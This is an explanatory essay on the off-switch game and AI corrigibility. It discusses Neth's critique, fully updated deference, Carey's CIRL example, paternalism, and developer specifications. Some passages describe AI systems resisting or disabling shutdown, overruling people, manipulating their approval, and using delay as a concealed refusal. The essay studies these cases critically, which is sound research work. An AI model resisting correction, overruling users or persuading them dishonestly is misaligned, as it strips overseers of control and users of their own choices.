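Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the original result depends on three strong premises. The machine must maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and have perfect access to the person's preferences.

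A machine might not satisfy the first premise if its designers wanted it to be especially careful about the worst case. Such a machine can prefer not to receive information because it might be misleading. The second premise is doubtful because exact updating takes too much computation in complicated problems. A sophisticated machine would know that its own updating could go wrong, which can sometimes give it a reason to reject free information.

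Neth's main example concerns the third premise. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is then worth 10 on average, and asking her and following her answer is worth 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, which makes Rob more confident that the booking is good for Alice. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Rob should book without asking once e is above about 1.2 percent. In Russell's version, that threshold is about 31 percent.

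Rob could get a wrong answer from Alice because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. She could also be sincere but not know what she would like, just as Harriet doesn't know whether she would like durian.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. If Rob can hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, hearing it never lowers his expected utility. But at an error rate of 2 percent, he would book the hotel whatever she said.

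Rob isn't being irrational if he is right about the hotel and about how often Alice errs. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify her preferences correctly, since the machine would defer when it was wrong. If people can make mistakes, whether the machine defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, and Neth thinks these may be just as hard to specify as preferences.

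### A system with nothing left to learn

A related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the person never makes mistakes. The robot defers because she knows something about her preferences that it doesn't. But it can learn about them by watching her, and the more it learns, the less it gains from deferring. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 9.8 on average and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. The robot should then act without asking if asking reduces the expected value by more than 0.1, or if she errs more than 1 percent of the time. A robot that expected to reach this point might resist being switched off now so that it could finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that a robot with other ways to learn what she wants may have a reason to disable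 the switch, learn in those ways, and then decide.

The obvious objection is that a robot that has correctly learned what a person wants has no need to defer to her. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, raises this objection but concedes that not deferring may be fine if the robot really can infer her true preferences from her behavior.

However, a robot can finish learning and still be wrong. If Robbie has ruled out any value below 25 cents for Harriet's paperclips, and the true value is lower, more evidence only makes him surer of a wrong figure. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It would have a reason to consult people about the color, but not about whether to make the paperclips.

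Defenders of Russell's approach can answer that the fault then lies in the robot's starting assumptions, not in its uncertainty. A robot that gave some probability to every preference Harriet might have would not rule out her true ones. This answer is correct but doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to write down such assumptions and compute with them. The robot would also need the right model of human behavior to tell Harriet's preferences from her errors.

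A better reply is that people's preferences change. If Harriet is still forming her tastes, or may acquire new ones, a robot that has learned everything about her so far should still expect its knowledge to go out of date. It would have a reason to keep consulting her, provided its model allowed for such changes.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a fault in a robot's model can make its off switch fail. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a kind of assistance game. In Carey's example, a programming error has a 10 percent chance of reversing a sign in the robot's formula for the person's reward. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action worth −50 to her, thinking it is worth +54. It ignores her order to shut down because no preference it considers possible would make shutting down better. This happens 5 percent of the time, which lowers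 her expected total by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 when things go well, so no instructions she gives can make her expected total positive.

If the designers instead build the robot to shut down whenever she tells it to, she can gain 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concludes that whether the robot obeys a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, such as one small part of the program that engineers have verified, rather than on the whole model being right.

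A system with a working off switch isn't necessarily helpful. An assistant that always stops when Harriet tells it to could still recommend the wrong boots. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a system can respond to human correction without benefiting people, and vice versa.

### Overruling people for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own benefit. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide whether to cross.

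A man about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, is in the same position as the man at the unsafe bridge. Stopping him serves a preference he already has, and a few seconds' delay could kill him. We don't need a detailed theory of his values to be confident that he would be grateful.

Harriet's fruit salad is different, because someone could have told her about the durian and offered her a piece. She might love the taste and still be angry about the trick. If choosing what she eats matters to her, it is part of her all-things-considered preferences, and a system that counts only her enjoyment leaves it out. Some people think that autonomy, or running one's own life, has value even when the person doesn't care about it. On either view, being overruled is a loss. When e was 0.45, acting without asking was worth 2 and deferring was worth 1.5. If the loss from being overruled is more than 0.5,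 deferring is better.

A system may also be wrong about how reliable it is, and high confidence doesn't protect against this because the same model produces both the confidence and the mistake. Suppose the system is 95 percent sure that an action is worth +10 to a person instead of −10, and she errs 20 percent of the time. By its own estimate, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 7.5. But if it is right only 60 percent of the time when it is this confident, acting is really worth 2 and deferring is worth 4.

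The case for asking before acting is stronger when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose an action has a 95 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 percent chance of a bad outcome. If the bad outcome is worth −10, the system should defer only if the person errs less than 5 percent of the time. If the bad outcome is permanent and worth −100, it should defer as long as the person errs less than about 34 percent of the time. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. Failing to ask even once could be disastrous in that case.

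But when the person, rather than the machine, wants to do something irreversible, deferring to her risks a permanent loss. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait, whoever proposes the action, but not always a reason to defer.

People can also agree in advance to be overruled, as Ulysses did when he told his crew to ignore his pleas to be untied. Chan and colleagues' assistant sometimes ordered Harriet a different lunch from the one she suggested, so that she would try everything. She could reasonably accept that arrangement for lunches but not for careers.

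### Comply, warn, delay or refuse

A system rarely has to choose between obeying someone and overruling her. It can comply, give her a warning and then let her decide, delay the action, or refuse to help. Refusing is milder than overruling her, because she may still be able to do the thing herself or find help elsewhere. Which response is best depends partly on why she may be mistaken:

| Response | Experiential uncertainty | Computational uncertainty | Informational uncertainty |
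|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Good for small, reversible choices, which also serve as trials | Good if a rough decision loses her little | Good once she has the facts |
| Warn | Weak, unless people like her have tried it | Good if she can understand and check the result | Usually best |
| Delay | Good if she can try the thing meanwhile | Good if she will use the time to think | Good if the missing fact will arrive soon |
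| Refuse | Hard to justify, as the system seldom knows her taste better | Only for a severe loss that she cannot work out in time | Only for severe harm when there is no time to explain |

Suppose Alice tells her assistant to accept the mining job today. If the assistant has seen the owners' plan to close the mine, it should tell her. If she hasn't worked out whether she could live on the pay, it can calculate that for her. If she has never been underground, neither facts nor calculations will help much, but if the offer stays open until Friday, the assistant can suggest that she visit the mine first. If she still wants the job after all this, it should accept the offer for her.

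A warning also makes her answer better evidence. In the earlier example, the system thought there was a 60 percent chance that the action was good for her. If she refuses when her error rate is 45 percent, that chance falls only to 55 percent, so the system still has some reason to think she is mistaken. If she refuses after a warning has cut her error rate to 20 percent, the chance falls to 27 percent. A system that gives an informed refusal no more weight than an uninformed one will overrule her too often.

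This works only if the assistant's warnings are honest. If the assistant can talk Alice into approving whatever it proposes, her approval carries no information, and deferring to her is worth 2, the same as acting without her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes truthful communication among its requirements partly because a system could otherwise use false reasons to persuade people to switch it off.

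Delaying a decision can amount to refusing without saying so. If the assistant keeps asking Alice to reconsider until Friday has passed, it has made the decision for her. A delay should therefore have a purpose and an end date, and Alice should be able to cut it short unless the danger is severe.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

Developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the company aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as this is safe and feasible. It also lists minimizing harm as a principle. Together, these aims favor complying or warning in ordinary cases and allow refusal in dangerous ones.

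OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. This matters most for informational uncertainty, since a user with a false premise may be asking for the wrong thing. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* also lists an October 29, 2026 update with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight.

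*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic says it generally prefers judgment and broad principles to fixed rules, because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, but it keeps firm rules for a few kinds of high-stakes behavior. It also wants the models to give high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct them, including by shutting them down. That is close to Carey's recommendation, because a model is supposed to accept correction even when it is confident that it is right. But a model can accept being shut down without doing whatever a user asks, and it can still tell Alice that she is about to take a job in a mine that will close.
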